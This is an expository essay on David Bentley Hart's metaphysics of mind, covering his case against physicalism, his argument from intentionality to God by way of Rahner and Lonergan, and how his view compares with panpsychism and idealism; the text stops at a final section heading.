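# David Bentley Hart's metaphysics of mind: idealism, panpsychism, divine consciousness and the impossibility of machine minds

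## What does Hart claim about mind, and what picture of nature does he reject?

David Bentley Hart (born 1965) is an American philosopher, theologian and scholar of religion, a convert to Eastern Orthodox Christianity who works at the University of Notre Dame. He argues that mind is more basic than matter, and that the mind on which everything else depends is God's. He therefore rejects physicalism, the view that everything real, including mind, is physical or wholly determined by the physical. He is broadly an idealist, since idealism covers views that treat mind as fundamental and matter as dependent on it. His position also has something in common with panpsychism, the view that mind or experience is present throughout nature. The modern form of panpsychism usually extends mind or experience down to the basic particles, and Hart thinks this form only moves the puzzle of mind to a smaller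 scale.

Four of Hart's works bear directly on mind. *The Experience of God* (2013) defends classical theism, the view that God is not one being among others but the infinite, simple (partless) source of all being. Hart's definition, quoted in Commonweal, describes God as "perfectly transcendent of all things" and for that very reason present in all of them. In March 2016 he led a colloquium at Notre Dame funded by the Templeton Foundation, which was supporting research on "the place of mind within nature". In his paper for the colloquium, *Mind, Soul, World* (Hart 2016), he proposed to ask instead about the place of nature within mind, and he called the conclusion he was working toward "theistic idealism". *The Illusionist* (Hart 2017) is a hostile review of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* by Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who had spent five decades on a materialist account of the mind.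 The book that the colloquium was meant to support grew into *All Things Are Full of Gods* (Hart 2024), a work of more than 500 pages that Yale published in August 2024.

### Four gods and a rose

*All Things Are Full of Gods* is a dialogue modeled on Plato's, in which four Greek gods talk in a garden for six days. Psyche, a once-mortal goddess whose name means "soul", makes most of the arguments against materialism. Her husband Eros and the messenger god Hermes support her, Hermes mainly on language. Hephaistos, the smith god who built self-moving machines, is the only one who defends materialism.

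Zachary Gubler notes in his review for Wayfare that Psyche speaks for Hart, and the reviewer in The Bulwark's *God Talk* hears Hart's own tone and cadence in her speeches. But Gubler also gathers from the book's introduction that Hart at times finds a kindred spirit in Hephaistos, the physicalist, and Worrell-Welch, in *A Philosophy to Generate and Sustain Better Societies*, reads all the characters as embodying Hart's "own internal conflict". Hephaistos ends the book unconvinced, but he argues against three opponents and, Worrell-Welch complains, seldom gets more than passing remarks. To test the arguments fairly, readers therefore sometimes have to give him a better reply than Hart wrote for him.

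The conversation starts from a flower. Psyche has picked a rose, and she did not do it on impulse: she wanted the blossom, she also wanted to leave it where it looked so well, and she weighed the one wish against the other before she acted. Afterwards she thought the matter over, in words and in a logical order. From this small episode she draws a remarkable number of conclusions, set out in the book's opening pages, which appeared separately as The Lamp's *The Irreducible*:

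- Mental acts do not reduce to material causes. Consciousness, the unity of the mind and intentionality (the directedness of mental acts: a thought is about something, a desire is for something) belong to a reality more basic than the physical.
- The mechanical view of nature, dominant in the West for about four centuries, is incoherent and fits the evidence badly.
- Reality has a spiritual foundation, and the material order originates there.
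- Every rational act, even recognising an object, depends on the mind's constant orientation toward an infinite horizon of intelligibility, and that horizon is God.
- Everything that exists does so through an infinite act of intelligence, which is again God.
- The brain does not produce the mind, no science of the present kind will explain how the two are related, and no machine will ever think.

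Hephaistos replies that this is rather extravagant, given the evidence, and he is surely right if the rose is the only evidence. Psyche uses the episode as an example of an everyday act that involves a purpose, a choice between reasons, concepts and a single point of view, all at once. Her claims about God need separate arguments. The negative claims come first, and they depend on what she and Hart mean by the mechanical view.

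### The machine and the ghost

The mechanical philosophy is the early modern picture of nature as mindless matter moved by forces, with no purposes of its own. In his review of Dennett, Hart tells its history in two stages. Philosophers in Aristotle's line had explained things by their forms and ends as well as by what pushed them, so they saw nature as akin to intellect and mind as belonging in it. In the first stage, seventeenth-century investigators set ends aside to study matter and motion, and assigned felt qualities such as colour and tone to the immaterial soul. Hart does not much object to this as a rule of method. He objects to the second stage, when people turned a way of studying particular things into a theory of all reality. They had left mind out of nature for the sake of the method, but now they concluded that nature contains none, and had to explain mind by whatever remained.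 Psyche asks whether mechanism can explain what it excluded from the start.

Hart credits René Descartes with seeing clearly that, if matter is what the mechanists say it is, the faintest sensation is as alien to it as the highest reasoning. Anyone who accepts this view of matter can either adopt Descartes's dualism, in which an immaterial soul operates a bodily machine, or hold that there is only the machine and that its workings produce mind. Hart describes the choice as one between a ghost that mysteriously animates a machine and "a machine miraculously generating a ghost". He rejects both options because both accept the mechanists' view of matter.

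He thinks the older alternative had neither problem. In a sentence from the introduction, quoted in Christianity Today's *David Bentley Hart’s Brain-Breaking Argument for the Supremacy of the Mind* (2024), he writes that most developed philosophies, East and West, once took mind or something mindlike to be the more original truth of things. The ancient atomists were an exception. The history shows that the mechanical picture had a beginning and that people had reasons for adopting it other than having refuted its rivals, though the older view's age is not evidence for it.

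A physicalist today may object that nobody still believes in seventeenth-century matter, since physics now deals in fields and quantum states rather than small colliding lumps. Hart answers that the views descended from the mechanical philosophy still share its relevant feature, a physical world whose complete description would mention no purposes or points of view. Psyche nevertheless qualifies her claim, saying that physical events cannot produce mental ones when they are "understood mechanistically, at least". This leaves a large exception, which Hephaistos later tries to use.

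### How much "consciousness" covers

Hart uses the word "consciousness" to mean "more or less the entirety of mental life". English-speaking philosophers often reserve it for qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the sound of a flute. Many of them regard qualia as the one hard problem and expect ordinary functional explanation to account for the rest of the mind. Hart thinks this expectation is badly wrong. He cannot see how electrochemical changes from one brain state to the next could account for reasoning, which moves from premise to conclusion by logic. He finds the same difficulty in explaining abstraction, the use of signs and the unity of experience.

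In his review of Dennett, Hart uses the unity of experience to make a regress argument. Suppose that some part of the brain gathers sights, sounds and smells into one experience. That part has parts too, so something further must unify them, and so on without end. The argument works against a single master faculty, but it has less force against the view that unity belongs to the way the whole system is organised. In the 2016 paper, Hart responds that theories of that type treat objective data and subjective awareness as the same thing without saying so.

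Hart suspects that intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about things, is the worst difficulty of all. Gubler illustrates the problem in Wayfare with a pen tied to a branch, which the wind moves against a wall so that, by some fluke, it writes the first line of Wordsworth's "Tintern Abbey". Wordsworth's line is about something, but the identical marks on the wall are not. If nature consists entirely of things like wind and branches, it is hard to say where this aboutness comes from. Hart sees an even sharper conflict, because to intend something is to be directed at an end, and the mechanical philosophy removed ends from nature.

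### Two arguments against physicalism

Psyche's first argument starts from the rules of science. A scientific description must be third-person, reporting structures and causes that any suitably placed observer could check. Experience is entirely first-person, since it exists as someone's perspective, which nobody else can observe from outside. One can watch another person wince, and record every nerve that fires, without observing the pain. The scientific method requires investigators to remove whatever is merely subjective from their account, so when they study subjectivity, they must remove the thing they want to explain. More data will not help, because each new correlation between a brain event and an experience is another instance of the puzzle. Nor does correlation show which side depends on which. Psyche says the brain could be an instrument that the mind uses, and the correlations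 would not rule this out.

This argument is strongest for felt experience. It does not obviously extend to everything Hart includes in "consciousness", because logical validity and the meanings of words are public; two people can inspect the same proof. For reasoning and reference, Hart has to rely on his separate claims about intentionality, which a physicalist who made concessions about pain might still reject.

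The second argument concerns emergence, the appearance in a complex whole of properties that its parts lack. Dennett holds that natural selection accumulates small abilities that work without any understanding, until at some level of complexity they amount to understanding. Hart accuses him of what he calls the "pleonastic fallacy", the attempt to explain away an absolute difference in quality by positing an indefinite number of tiny differences in quantity. Hart argues that each step only leads from objective events that nobody experiences to slightly more complicated objective events. If no single step produces subjective experience, a million steps will not either, and making them smaller only makes the jump harder to locate. The usefulness of experience to an organism does not explain how it arose, since selection can preserve only what was already possible.

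One objection is that wholes in nature often have properties their parts lack. Hydrogen burns and oxygen feeds a flame, yet water puts fires out. Hart agrees, and thinks the example supports him. In a passage from the book quoted in Seen & Unseen's *The provocateur philosopher who wants to wean us off the junk food*, he says that deriving physical properties from other physical properties is "no great problem". Water's behavior follows from how its ingredients behave in combination, and anyone can observe both the ingredients and the result. But a mind has an interior, he argues, and none of its ingredients has one. In the 2016 paper, Hart says that a whole may have properties different in kind from those of its parts, but that "emergence" amounts to magic unless the difference can be logically traced to the parts.

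Brennan (2026), in the critical review *David Bentley Hart*, objects that the pleonastic fallacy is not a standard fallacy and that its meaning remains unclear. The definition in the Dennett review seems clear enough. The argument's weakness is that many real differences arise by small steps with no sharp first instance, and Hephaistos holds that the difference between chemistry and life is one of these. Gradual explanation is a fallacy only where the difference is absolute, and the two sides dispute whether the difference between brain events and experience is absolute. The second argument therefore succeeds or fails with the first.

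### Is the gap in the world or only in the explanation?

In his best reply, Hephaistos concedes that there appears to be a gap between first and third person, but suggests that perhaps the absolute distinction is "only apparent rather than real". He offers several ways this might be true. Consciousness might be a kind of illusion that many unconscious processes generate together. Matter might have hidden properties that are already subjective in some sense. Or the mental and the physical might be two sides of one continuum that nobody has yet described properly.

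Psyche rejects the first suggestion because an illusion has to appear to someone. Hart makes the same point against Dennett, and adds that a conviction, true or false, is already a mental state with content. This addition matters because a physicalist could otherwise say that the "illusion" is just a false judgement the brain makes about its own workings. On Hart's view, a judgement needs explaining as much as a sensation does.

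The last suggestion is harder to dismiss. Someone may know a novelist by her pen name and a neighbour by her real name without suspecting that they are the same woman. "Pain" and the neurologist's account of it might likewise describe one thing, even if we can see no connection between the two descriptions. Psyche answers that the obstacle is logical. A further fact would settle the novelist's identity, but Psyche says that any further fact science could supply about mind would be another third-person fact, and so would fall on the same side of the divide as all the others. She therefore refuses what she calls promissory notes on future discoveries. If scientists one day gave up the third-person rule and found a language for both sides, they would have changed the meaning of "physical" so much that it would no longer name what the sciences now study.

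This is a serious answer, but it shows only that a certain kind of description has limits. Psyche wants the stronger conclusion that physical events *could not* produce mental ones, and for that she needs the further premise that nothing can arise from a basis that does not make it intelligible. A physicalist may deny this premise and accept that some identities or dependencies are brute facts. Psyche comes close to allowing this herself when she says that an electrical pulse is not a thought, or that if it is, we have no language for describing the identity. Hart does hold the premise, which is his 2016 rule about parts and wholes, and it agrees with his wider conviction that whatever is real is in principle knowable. But that conviction is already part of his positive picture of the world, and a physicalist need not start from it.

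Hart is also more cautious in his own voice than in Psyche's. Psyche speaks of "utter certainty", but in his review of Dennett, Hart writes that there "probably never can be" a causal account connecting brain events to experience. He even allows that intentional consciousness might have arisen from some improbable combination of physical ingredients.

### If physicalism failed

Even if both arguments succeed, several positions remain possible. Dualists accept everything Psyche says about the gap and conclude that there are two kinds of substance. Hart objects that "reason abhors a dualism", but this expresses a preference for simple theories and doesn't disprove dualism. Panpsychists can hold that matter has experience from the start. Others can find purpose and mindlike order in nature without God, as Gubler points out in reference to the atheist philosopher Thomas Nagel, because the step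 to an infinite mind depends on further arguments about the ultimate source of things.

Psyche concedes part of this on the first day. She admits that the difference between subjective and objective does not by itself rule out hidden propensities in matter. She therefore agrees with Hephaistos to argue first against physicalism, and only if that goes reasonably well to try to show that infinite mind is the most reasonable alternative. Later she moves faster. *The Mysteries of Mind*, a second review in Wayfare, quotes her inferring that if the physical order cannot be the ground of mind, then mind must be the ground of the physical order. That follows only if one of the two has to ground the other. Both might instead rest on some third thing, or neither might rest on anything. The theologian David Brown (2025) has a similar worry. In a review also headed *All Things Are Full of Gods*, he is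 sympathetic to the attack on easy reductions, but finds that Hart moves too quickly to conclusions that are no more secure, and thinks that some version of physicalism may yet prove true. Hart faults materialists for supposing that they win by default once they have rejected Descartes's soul. By the same standard, his own view needs positive support from what minds do when they think.

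## Why does Hart think every act of thought depends on an infinite mind?

Hart looks for that support in intentionality. In his 2016 colloquium paper, Hart calls it the axis on which his project turns from criticism of other theories to a metaphysical proposal of his own. He offers the proposal there only as "vague gestures", and its steps run into one another, but one can separate out six:

1. Mental acts aim at ends.
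2. The mind seeks every finite end in the light of truth, goodness, beauty and being as such.
3. Inquiry assumes that reality is intelligible without limit.
4. To exist is to be knowable in principle.
5. Unlimited intelligibility implies an unlimited act of understanding.
6. That act is God, in whom being and consciousness coincide.

An example shows how they connect. A woman is writing a caption for a photograph of her grandparents' wedding. She remembers the year as 1951 but is not quite sure, so she checks the marriage certificate. It gives 1952, and she changes the caption.

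### What she wants when she checks the date

Light from the certificate reaches her eyes along with light from the table and the lamp. She picks out four digits and takes them as evidence about a wedding. Hart contrasts the endless series of physical causes acting on the senses with the mind's attention, which is selective and takes things under some aspect. Intentionality, he says, "is nothing but teleology", meaning that it consists entirely in being directed at ends. Physicalists agree that people aim at things but disagree with Hart about what explains it.

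She may well have preferred 1951, the year in the family story, but she gives it up because she wants the true date, and that standard would apply equally to any other question. Hart generalises from cases like this. He thinks that in every mental act the mind is already directed toward truth, goodness, beauty and being as such, beyond any finite object. This can be called the mind's transcendental orientation. On his view nobody desires a finite thing purely for itself, because we can recognise and judge it only by reference to a final end.

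Hart takes the word "transcendental" from medieval philosophy. Leung explains in *Transcendentality and Nothingness in Sartre's Atheistic Ontology* that the scholastics held that oneness, truth and goodness belong to every being and reflect God's perfections. Immanuel Kant later used the word for conditions the mind needs to have any experience, and warned against drawing conclusions from them about what lies beyond experience. Hart means it in both senses. He also denies that the orientation is a psychological state, so a bored clerk who copies out dates without caring about them is no counterexample, because the clerk still has to take one date as right and another as wrong.

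Much of this comes from Karl Rahner (1904–1984), a German Jesuit theologian who started from the act of asking a question. Duns (2009), in *Recovering Rahner's Concept of Being in Spirit in the World*, explains his reasoning. Any question about a particular thing rests on a question about being as a whole. To ask that question, a person must already have some acquaintance with being as a whole, or she would not know what she was asking about. But she cannot possess it completely, or she would have no need to ask. Rahner called this acquaintance the *Vorgriff*, a reaching ahead. *Rahner Retrospective III* (1981) describes it as a prior hold on reality as a whole that we rely on whenever we handle things or form concepts of them. On Rahner's view, reality as a whole is the background against which a date can count as a fact, even though the woman with the certificate is not thinking about that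 background. Hart is "largely persuaded" by Rahner's further claim that this background is God, so that every ordinary experience includes an implicit experience of the infinite.

The further claim is much harder to accept. Whatever the woman finds out, she can always ask something else. But a child who has learned to count can always add one without having grasped a completed infinity, and thought may be unlimited only in this sense. Duns reports that the theologian Karen Kilby finds Rahner's argument for the *Vorgriff* unconvincing, and that she thinks arguments from something we do to what must be true for us to be able to do it never succeed. Duns replies that she has separated the argument from the metaphysics Rahner inherited from Thomas Aquinas, in which being and knowing belong together from the start. He may be right about Rahner. But then Hart cannot use Rahner to persuade anyone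 who doubts that being and knowing belong together, which is the conclusion Hart wants to reach.

### A world open to understanding

Suppose the parish register, unlike the certificate, gives 1951. The woman would look for a clerk's error or a second ceremony, and would assume that an explanation exists even if she never found it. Hart thinks all inquiry works like this. People devote years to research because they assume that rational thought and the order of things fit together, and he sees no limit to this assumption. He adds that we understand more as we explain more with fewer and simpler ideas, as physicists did when they explained falling apples and orbiting planets with one law. We would understand a thing completely if we had an idea of it that left nothing about it unexplained. Hart calls the assumption that reality is intelligible to this extent a "tacit faith" and does not claim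 to have proved it.

Hart uses an old puzzle to argue that whatever exists is knowable. If nobody could perceive or think about a thing in any way, even in principle, and the thing couldn't perceive or think about itself either, how would it differ from nothing? One might object that this confuses what we could tell apart with what is really different. Hart reasonably replies that anything that exists, whether a particle or a universe, has to be something in particular, and so has some order that a sufficiently able mind could grasp.

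Hart then goes further and suggests that to exist *fully* is to be manifest to consciousness. He expects to show that being and intelligibility are, at some point, the same concept, as it seems to him many ancient and medieval philosophers thought. The puzzle does not establish these claims, and Hart qualifies with "perhaps" even the weaker claim that only what could in principle be known can exist.

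### Lonergan's argument

So far Hart has argued that there are things to understand, but not that an infinite mind understands them. For that he turns to Bernard Lonergan (1904–1984), a Canadian Jesuit philosopher. In *Insight* (1957), Lonergan gave a short argument: if the real is completely intelligible, God exists; the real is completely intelligible; therefore God exists. In *The General Character of Lonergan's Natural Theology*, a group of drafts for a talk, he breaks this argument into four claims and gives a reason for each.

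- **The real is being.** By "being" he means whatever we ask about and would know by answering correctly. As a boy he told a friend that air was nothing, until he shook his hand and felt it. He thinks that adults often keep this childish test, on which the real is whatever one can feel or see, and he wants to replace it with the test of a correct answer.
- **Being is completely intelligible.** What we know by understanding must be intelligible. If we also refuse to brush any question aside arbitrarily, which he calls obscurantism, then every question demands an intelligent answer.
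- **If so, there is an unrestricted act of understanding.** Nothing in the world, and not even the world as a whole, fully explains itself.
- **If there is such an act, God exists.** Its properties coincide with those that tradition attributes to God.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about an unrestricted act of understanding. The grandparents married in 1952 because the grandfather came home from the army that year. He came home because his term of service ended, and that depended on laws, births and a war, each of which depended on other things. Lonergan argues that such a chain only replaces one matter of fact with another, whether it runs back forever or goes in a circle. He thinks evolution cannot supply the ultimate explanation either, because he regards it as a statistical process that merely happened to go as it did. He concludes that complete intelligibility requires a ground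 that explains itself and everything else, and he identifies this ground with an act of understanding that completely understands both.

Hart also has a shorter argument of his own. He says that an idea expresses a rational intention, so if being is completely intelligible, it must also be intelligence. He gives a confident version in *The Experience of God*, which the biologist Jerry Coyne quotes in a blog post, *David Bentley Hart: Humans' search for truth proves God* (2014). Hart writes that anyone who believes being is inexhaustibly intelligible also believes, "whether one wishes to acknowledge it or not", that reality comes from an inexhaustible intelligence. His conclusion depends most on this step, but three years later he wrote that Lonergan's argument for it convinces him "better than half the time".

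### Why only a simple God fits

In Lonergan's argument, the unrestricted act of understanding must have no parts, and its knowing and its being must be the same thing. If it had parts, it would depend on them and on whatever held them together. If it had to find out about a world separate from itself, its understanding would depend on that world and so would be restricted. A very large version of a human mind, which looked out over the world and knew every fact in it, could not end the search for explanations, because one could still ask why it exists and why the world outside it happens to fit its thoughts.

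Classical theists call this divine simplicity. DiSalvatore (2015), in a review of *The Experience of God*, notes that the God of that book is utterly simple, and that the craftsman god whom modern atheists reject is irrelevant. The arguments for an ultimate source that Gubler mentions in Wayfare also lead to the conclusion that it cannot have parts. Hart holds that a simple God can still know many different things, because God knows all things in knowing himself, without consulting anything else.

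Hart thinks finite minds participate in God's mind, which means that they have in a limited way what God is without limit. He describes all finite consciousness as a restricted instance of God's unrestricted act. Psyche, in a passage that Gubler quotes, compares individual minds to prisms that capture part of the light of one great thought. Hart thinks that looking inward also leads to God, because the unity of experience must ultimately rest on something simple. He would even say that the mind, considered in terms of its goal, is God, and he connects this formula with the Upanishads.

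### What Coyne's criticism reaches

Hart gives these steps very different amounts of support. He argues for the transcendental orientation by describing what people do when they think, and the description is persuasive as far as a standard of truth goes. He also argues that whatever exists is knowable. But he assumes that reality is intelligible without limit, and Lonergan's argument for an unrestricted act of understanding depends on that assumption. If there is such an act, its identity with a simple God follows fairly well. First Things' *A New Apologetic* notes that in *The Experience of God* Hart repeatedly says he only wants to contrast a theist's picture of reality with its rival, which is less than a proof.

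In The New Republic in April 2014, Coyne called Hart's book a sophisticated version of the God-of-the-gaps argument, in which believers credit God with whatever science has not yet explained. This objection has some force against Hart's claims about what physicalism cannot explain. But it does not apply to his argument from intelligibility, which starts from the fact that we can explain things and would gain support from each new discovery.

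Coyne also complains that Hart at times seems to identify God with beauty, consciousness and rationality, so that nothing could count against God's existence. In an earlier piece for The New Republic, written before he had read the book, he argued that a God defined as our most admirable aspirations exists by definition, and that we could just as easily define a god as our greed and duplicity. He is right that such definitions don't show that God exists. But Hart claims that truth and goodness have a *source*, and he needs Lonergan's argument, or something like it, to show this. A critic can refute such an argument by finding a false premise, even if no experiment bears on it.

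### Does the search show that there is something to find?

Umbrello (2026), in *Proof as Sign, Conversion as Condition*, reports more careful objections to Lonergan that apply equally to Hart. Louis Dupré denied that an unlimited desire to know shows reality to be ultimately intelligible. People also want to live forever, and wanting it does not show that they will. Ronald Hepburn treated complete intelligibility as an ideal that guides research. We have explained some things, so we proceed as if we could explain the next, and we can know a good deal without supposing that everything has an explanation. The woman with the certificate has to assume that the wedding took place in some year and that the records are evidence of which year, but not that there is a reason why anything exists.

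Hart answers that orientation toward truth is a condition of thinking, so nobody can give it up as one might give up hoping for immortality. Umbrello defends Lonergan similarly, arguing that judging and inquiring may already commit us to a demand for intelligibility that we cannot coherently deny while claiming to know something. But this shows at most that we have to think *as if* reality were intelligible throughout, which Hepburn could accept, whereas Hart needs it to actually be so. Hart seems aware of the difference, because he introduces the priority of mind over matter with the words "If none of this is an illusion".

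Lonergan was less cautious and held that talk of facts that cannot be explained is talk about nothing, since "being" just means what correct answers would tell us. Yet a person can have reasons for thinking that explanation stops somewhere. Lonergan allows in his drafts that some questions are illegitimate, provided one explains intelligently why. A critic might put "Why does anything exist?" among them, but would then have to give such an explanation.

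Lonergan did not expect to convince everybody. He says in the drafts that his premise expresses a particular philosophical position, and Umbrello recounts that he later concluded that one can never prove a horizon, the whole outlook within which an argument makes sense. The Lonergan scholar Bernard Tyrrell said that validating the argument presupposes an unrestricted commitment to complete intelligibility. Umbrello denies that this is a vicious circle, on the grounds that readers should discover the commitment in their own inquiry. But a reader who finds only Hepburn's working ideal there has no reason yet to accept Lonergan's premise.

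### Knowable, but by whom?

Coyne's only response to Hart's inference from intelligibility to intelligence is a joke that the argument is good for growing flowers. A commenter on his post objected that we understand dung quite well, though producing it takes no intelligence. Truths that nobody knows raise a related problem. Some definite number of guests sneezed during a wedding, and anyone there could have counted them, but nobody did. A fact can apparently be knowable without anyone ever knowing it, just as a glass can be breakable without anyone ever breaking it.

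Hart argues that even mindless processes have an intelligible order, and that our concepts could not capture this order unless something of the nature of an idea were already in things. He does not mean that a designer made the dung. A critic will reply that Hart has confused the structure of a thing with somebody's idea of that structure, since the sneezes had a number before anyone thought about it. Hart can fairly insist that the order is real and that we did not invent it, but this leaves open whether the order is anyone's thought.

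Lonergan avoids this difficulty because he looks for a ground that explains itself, rather than inferring a knower from each knowable fact. But in the drafts he moves straight from a completely intelligible ground to an act of understanding, without showing why the ground could not be necessary and mindless.

### Evolution and the fit between thought and world

Hart also argues from how well thought and the world match. He says a materialist would find it hard to explain consciousness, and far harder to explain how its concepts could capture the truth about physical things. The obvious reply is natural selection. Bertrand Russell gave a version of this reply in *Religion and Science* (1935), which a reader quotes under *Ross Douthat and David Bentley Hart tell us how to find religious truth* (2014) on the blog Why Evolution Is True. Russell wrote that normal perceptions have to be useful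 in the struggle for life, and so must have some correspondence with fact. For example, an animal that misjudges its jumps will leave fewer young.

Natural selection does not directly explain why people can date a wedding from a register, let alone do physics. But memory, language and the ability to compare reports were useful long before archives existed, and people have since extended these abilities by checking one another's results. In a world regular enough to reward such abilities, it is not so surprising that people get a good deal right.

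Hart replies that "a structural paradox cannot be resolved by a genetic narrative", meaning that a history of how minds arose does not tell us what a mind is. DiSalvatore reports that Hart makes a similar complaint about existence in *The Experience of God*, where he says people commit the genetic fallacy when they treat a thing's material history as a full explanation of it. Hart's reply has force if the question is how a thought can be about anything at all, but less if the question is why our thoughts are so often accurate, because a history of selection could explain their accuracy.

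Hart could give a better answer. In The Lamp's excerpt from the dialogue, Hermes accepts that life evolved but calls the standard Darwinian account a partial and local truth within a larger one. Whether or not his doubts about biology are justified, natural selection can fit minds only to a world that already has some order, and it cannot explain why there is such a world. A naturalist can explain the order by deeper laws, but must then accept those laws as a brute fact or look for still deeper ones. The dispute about evolution therefore depends on whether everything must have an explanation, which is the question on which Lonergan and Hepburn disagree.

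## Is Hart a panpsychist, an idealist or a follower of Vedanta?

Hart accepts some version of all three labels. Closer to Truth's profile *Bentley Hart’s Consciousness, Being, God*, which Hart checked, describes him as a monist, someone who holds that all reality comes down to one principle, and treats his monism as a form of idealism. It also describes his view as "an idealist form of panpsychism", but says this is oversimplified. The qualification matters because people use "panpsychism" for two very different views, and Hart holds only one of them.

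### Gods in everything, minds in particles

Hart took the title *All Things Are Full of Gods* from a saying attributed to Thales, as Seen & Unseen notes. Thales, a Greek philosopher of the sixth century BC, is also said to have thought that a magnet has a soul because it moves iron. In *Panpsychism in history*, Skrbina (2009) calls this kind of panpsychism the original conception of mind and says that foraging peoples saw agency and divinity throughout nature.

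Psyche holds a philosophical version of this older panpsychism. In the opening pages printed in *The Lamp*, she says that love and reason are present in all organic life, and life is "a kind of intentional intelligence pervading all things". Vernon, in *All Things Are Full Of Gods by David Bentley Hart*, quotes her closing hope that people will come to see themselves as living in "a universe full of gods and full of God". In his own voice, Hart praises the ancient and medieval thinkers who held that rational causes are already present in matter and direct it toward mind. This means that a stone has an order akin to thought and that the order comes from a mind, not that the stone feels anything.

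Philip Goff, a philosopher at Durham University, defends the modern form of panpsychism in *Galileo's Error* (2019). Physics describes what an electron does. Its mass makes it resist acceleration, and its charge makes it repel other electrons. But this leaves open what the electron is in itself. Goff's answer is that consciousness is the intrinsic nature of physical things, as Leidenhag explains in *Why a Panpsychist Should Adopt Theism* (2021). On this view, an electron has some extremely simple experience, and human experience comes from many such simple experiences. Goff thinks this theory is simpler than dualism because it needs only one kind of stuff.

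The podcaster Alex O'Connor's January 2026 interview with Hart has a segment headed "Why Panpsychism is False". Hart gives his reasons in an earlier plan for his book on mind, *Plan for a Book on the Science of Mind* (Church Life Journal), taken from his *Roland in Moonlight* (2020). It separates a "purely physicalist" panpsychism from a "classically idealist" one and makes two objections to the physicalist kind.

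The first is his complaint that panpsychism only moves the puzzle to a smaller scale. An atom would have one side that obeys mechanical laws and another that is aware and has purposes, and the relation between them is no less mysterious in an atom than in a brain. This works against a panpsychist who believes in two sides that have to interact. Goff can reply that there is only one thing, consciousness, and that physics describes how it behaves. Hart would then have to show that a thing with experience could not behave as electrons do.

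Hart's second objection is that consciousness exists only as an act, not as a property like mass or velocity, and an act needs an agent. One therefore cannot attribute consciousness to matter without saying who is conscious. A panpsychist can accept this and say that each particle is a tiny subject, but then has to explain how these tiny subjects could combine into one large one.

### The combination problem

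William James gave the classic illustration in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Twelve men are each told one word of a twelve-word sentence. However close they stand, and however hard each thinks of his word, nobody will be thinking the whole sentence. Similarly, billions of particles with tiny experiences do not obviously amount to one person who sees a garden. Jerry Coyne raises this problem against Goff in *Panpsychism* (2020), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, and says that *Galileo's Error* turned him away from panpsychism.

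One of Goff's replies is that small subjects may stand in a relation he calls phenomenal bonding, which joins them into a further subject. Physics would not reveal this relation, since it describes only what things do. Psyche would presumably call that a promissory note, but Hart also relies on a relation that no science could detect, the participation of finite minds in God's. In *Consciousness and Fundamental Reality* (2017), Goff explored a different answer, cosmopsychism, on which the universe as a whole is the basic conscious thing and human minds are aspects of it. Cosmopsychists don't have to explain how small minds combine into a large one, but they, like Hart, do have to explain how a single mind could include many separate ones.

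### Why a theist could accept conscious particles

Hart's belief in God does not require him to reject Goff's claim that particles are conscious. Leidenhag, a Christian theologian who defends panpsychism, argues that God could as easily have created a panpsychist universe as any other, and she sees advantages in one. Goff had argued that if God intervened in nature, scientists would notice events that had no physical explanation. Leidenhag replies that in a panpsychist world physical causes alone never fully explain an event, so God could act within the experience of creatures without leaving a gap that scientists would notice.

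She also thinks that panpsychists have a reason to become theists. Panpsychists typically deny that consciousness emerges from wholly unconscious matter, because they think this would be inexplicable or uncaused. If they demand the same kind of explanation for the universe as a whole, she argues, they have the start of an argument for God. Goff (2023), in *Should panpsychists be Christians?*, answers that they don't have to extend the demand that far, since one can consistently accept the universe as a brute fact while refusing to accept consciousness as one.

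Hart and Leidenhag start from the same objection to emergence, and both end with God. They disagree about whether particles are conscious because Hart thinks a conscious act must be unified and directed at ends, and he does not find such acts in matter as physics describes it. A theist who thinks of consciousness mainly as felt quality, as many panpsychists do, does not have this reason to deny that particles are conscious.

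### Does matter exist?

George Berkeley (1685–1753), an Irish bishop and the best-known idealist in English philosophy, denied that material substance exists. He held that a cherry is a bundle of ideas, made up of a certain red, a roundness and a taste. Ideas exist only in minds, but the cherry continues to exist when everyone leaves the kitchen because God still perceives it. God also produces the orderly ideas that people have when they come back.

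Psyche allows for something similar when she describes the material order as existing "to the degree that it exists at all", and adds that they may reserve judgement about this. Hart's own statements are less radical. In 2016 he described matter as a diminished or constricted effect of the fuller reality of spirit, which makes it dependent but real. The cherry has a form and ends of its own, and is more than an idea that God causes in someone's head.

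He does think that the world *as we know it*, with its separate objects spread out in space and time, exists only for consciousness. In the 2020 plan he suggests that a universe without mind would be a mass of indeterminate quantum potentialities, if it existed at all. Physicists disagree about how to interpret quantum theory, and many give consciousness no role in making things definite. Hart does not need the suggestion, since God would know even a planet that no animal had ever seen.

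According to Perry's summary in *Bernardo Kastrup on Universal Mind, Artificial Sentience, the Great Void*, the contemporary idealist Bernardo Kastrup holds that universal consciousness is all there ultimately is. For Kastrup, matter is how mental processes look from the outside. A brain scan shows what someone's thoughts look like to an observer, and he thinks stars and rocks are likewise what a mental life beyond our own looks like to us.

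Berkeley and Hart disagree with Kastrup about God. Kastrup's universal mind is part of nature and closer to instinct than to deliberate reason. The Essentia Foundation, which he directs, maintains that idealism is "entirely compatible with naturalism". Hart thinks a universal mind that simply happened to exist would need explaining as much as matter does.

Neutral monists, unlike idealists, think that mind and matter are both forms of some more basic third thing. Hart told Closer to Truth that this view seems to him "a dualism in denial about itself", since the third thing has to be mysteriously like and unlike both mind and matter. He prefers to start from mental agency, which we know at first hand. This is a fair reason for preferring idealism, but a neutral monist may answer that something can be familiar to us without being fundamental.

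### One mind and many selves

A mother has hidden her son's birthday present in the attic, and he does not know where it is. If both their minds depend on one infinite mind, and that mind knows the present is in the attic, why doesn't the boy know too?

This is the combination problem in reverse. Kastrup answers it by pointing to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person seems to have several personalities, some of which cannot recall what others did. He thinks living beings are dissociated parts of universal consciousness in much the same way. The comparison gives him a real case in which one mind appears to contain several points of view, though it makes individual life look like a disorder. Vernon, in *Dante on Idealism*, adds that minds also put their own contents onto others (projection) and take in the contents of others (introjection), and asks what this would mean for Kastrup's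 theory.

Hart cannot use Kastrup's answer, because dissociation splits a mind into parts and Hart's God has no parts. He relies instead on the image of light refracted by a prism. On this image, the boy's mind is not a piece of God's mind that doesn't know about the attic. But a prism is not itself light, and on Hart's view nothing exists outside God that could do the refracting. Hart still has to explain where the restriction on the boy's mind comes from, and the materials for his answer are largely Indian.

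### "You are that"

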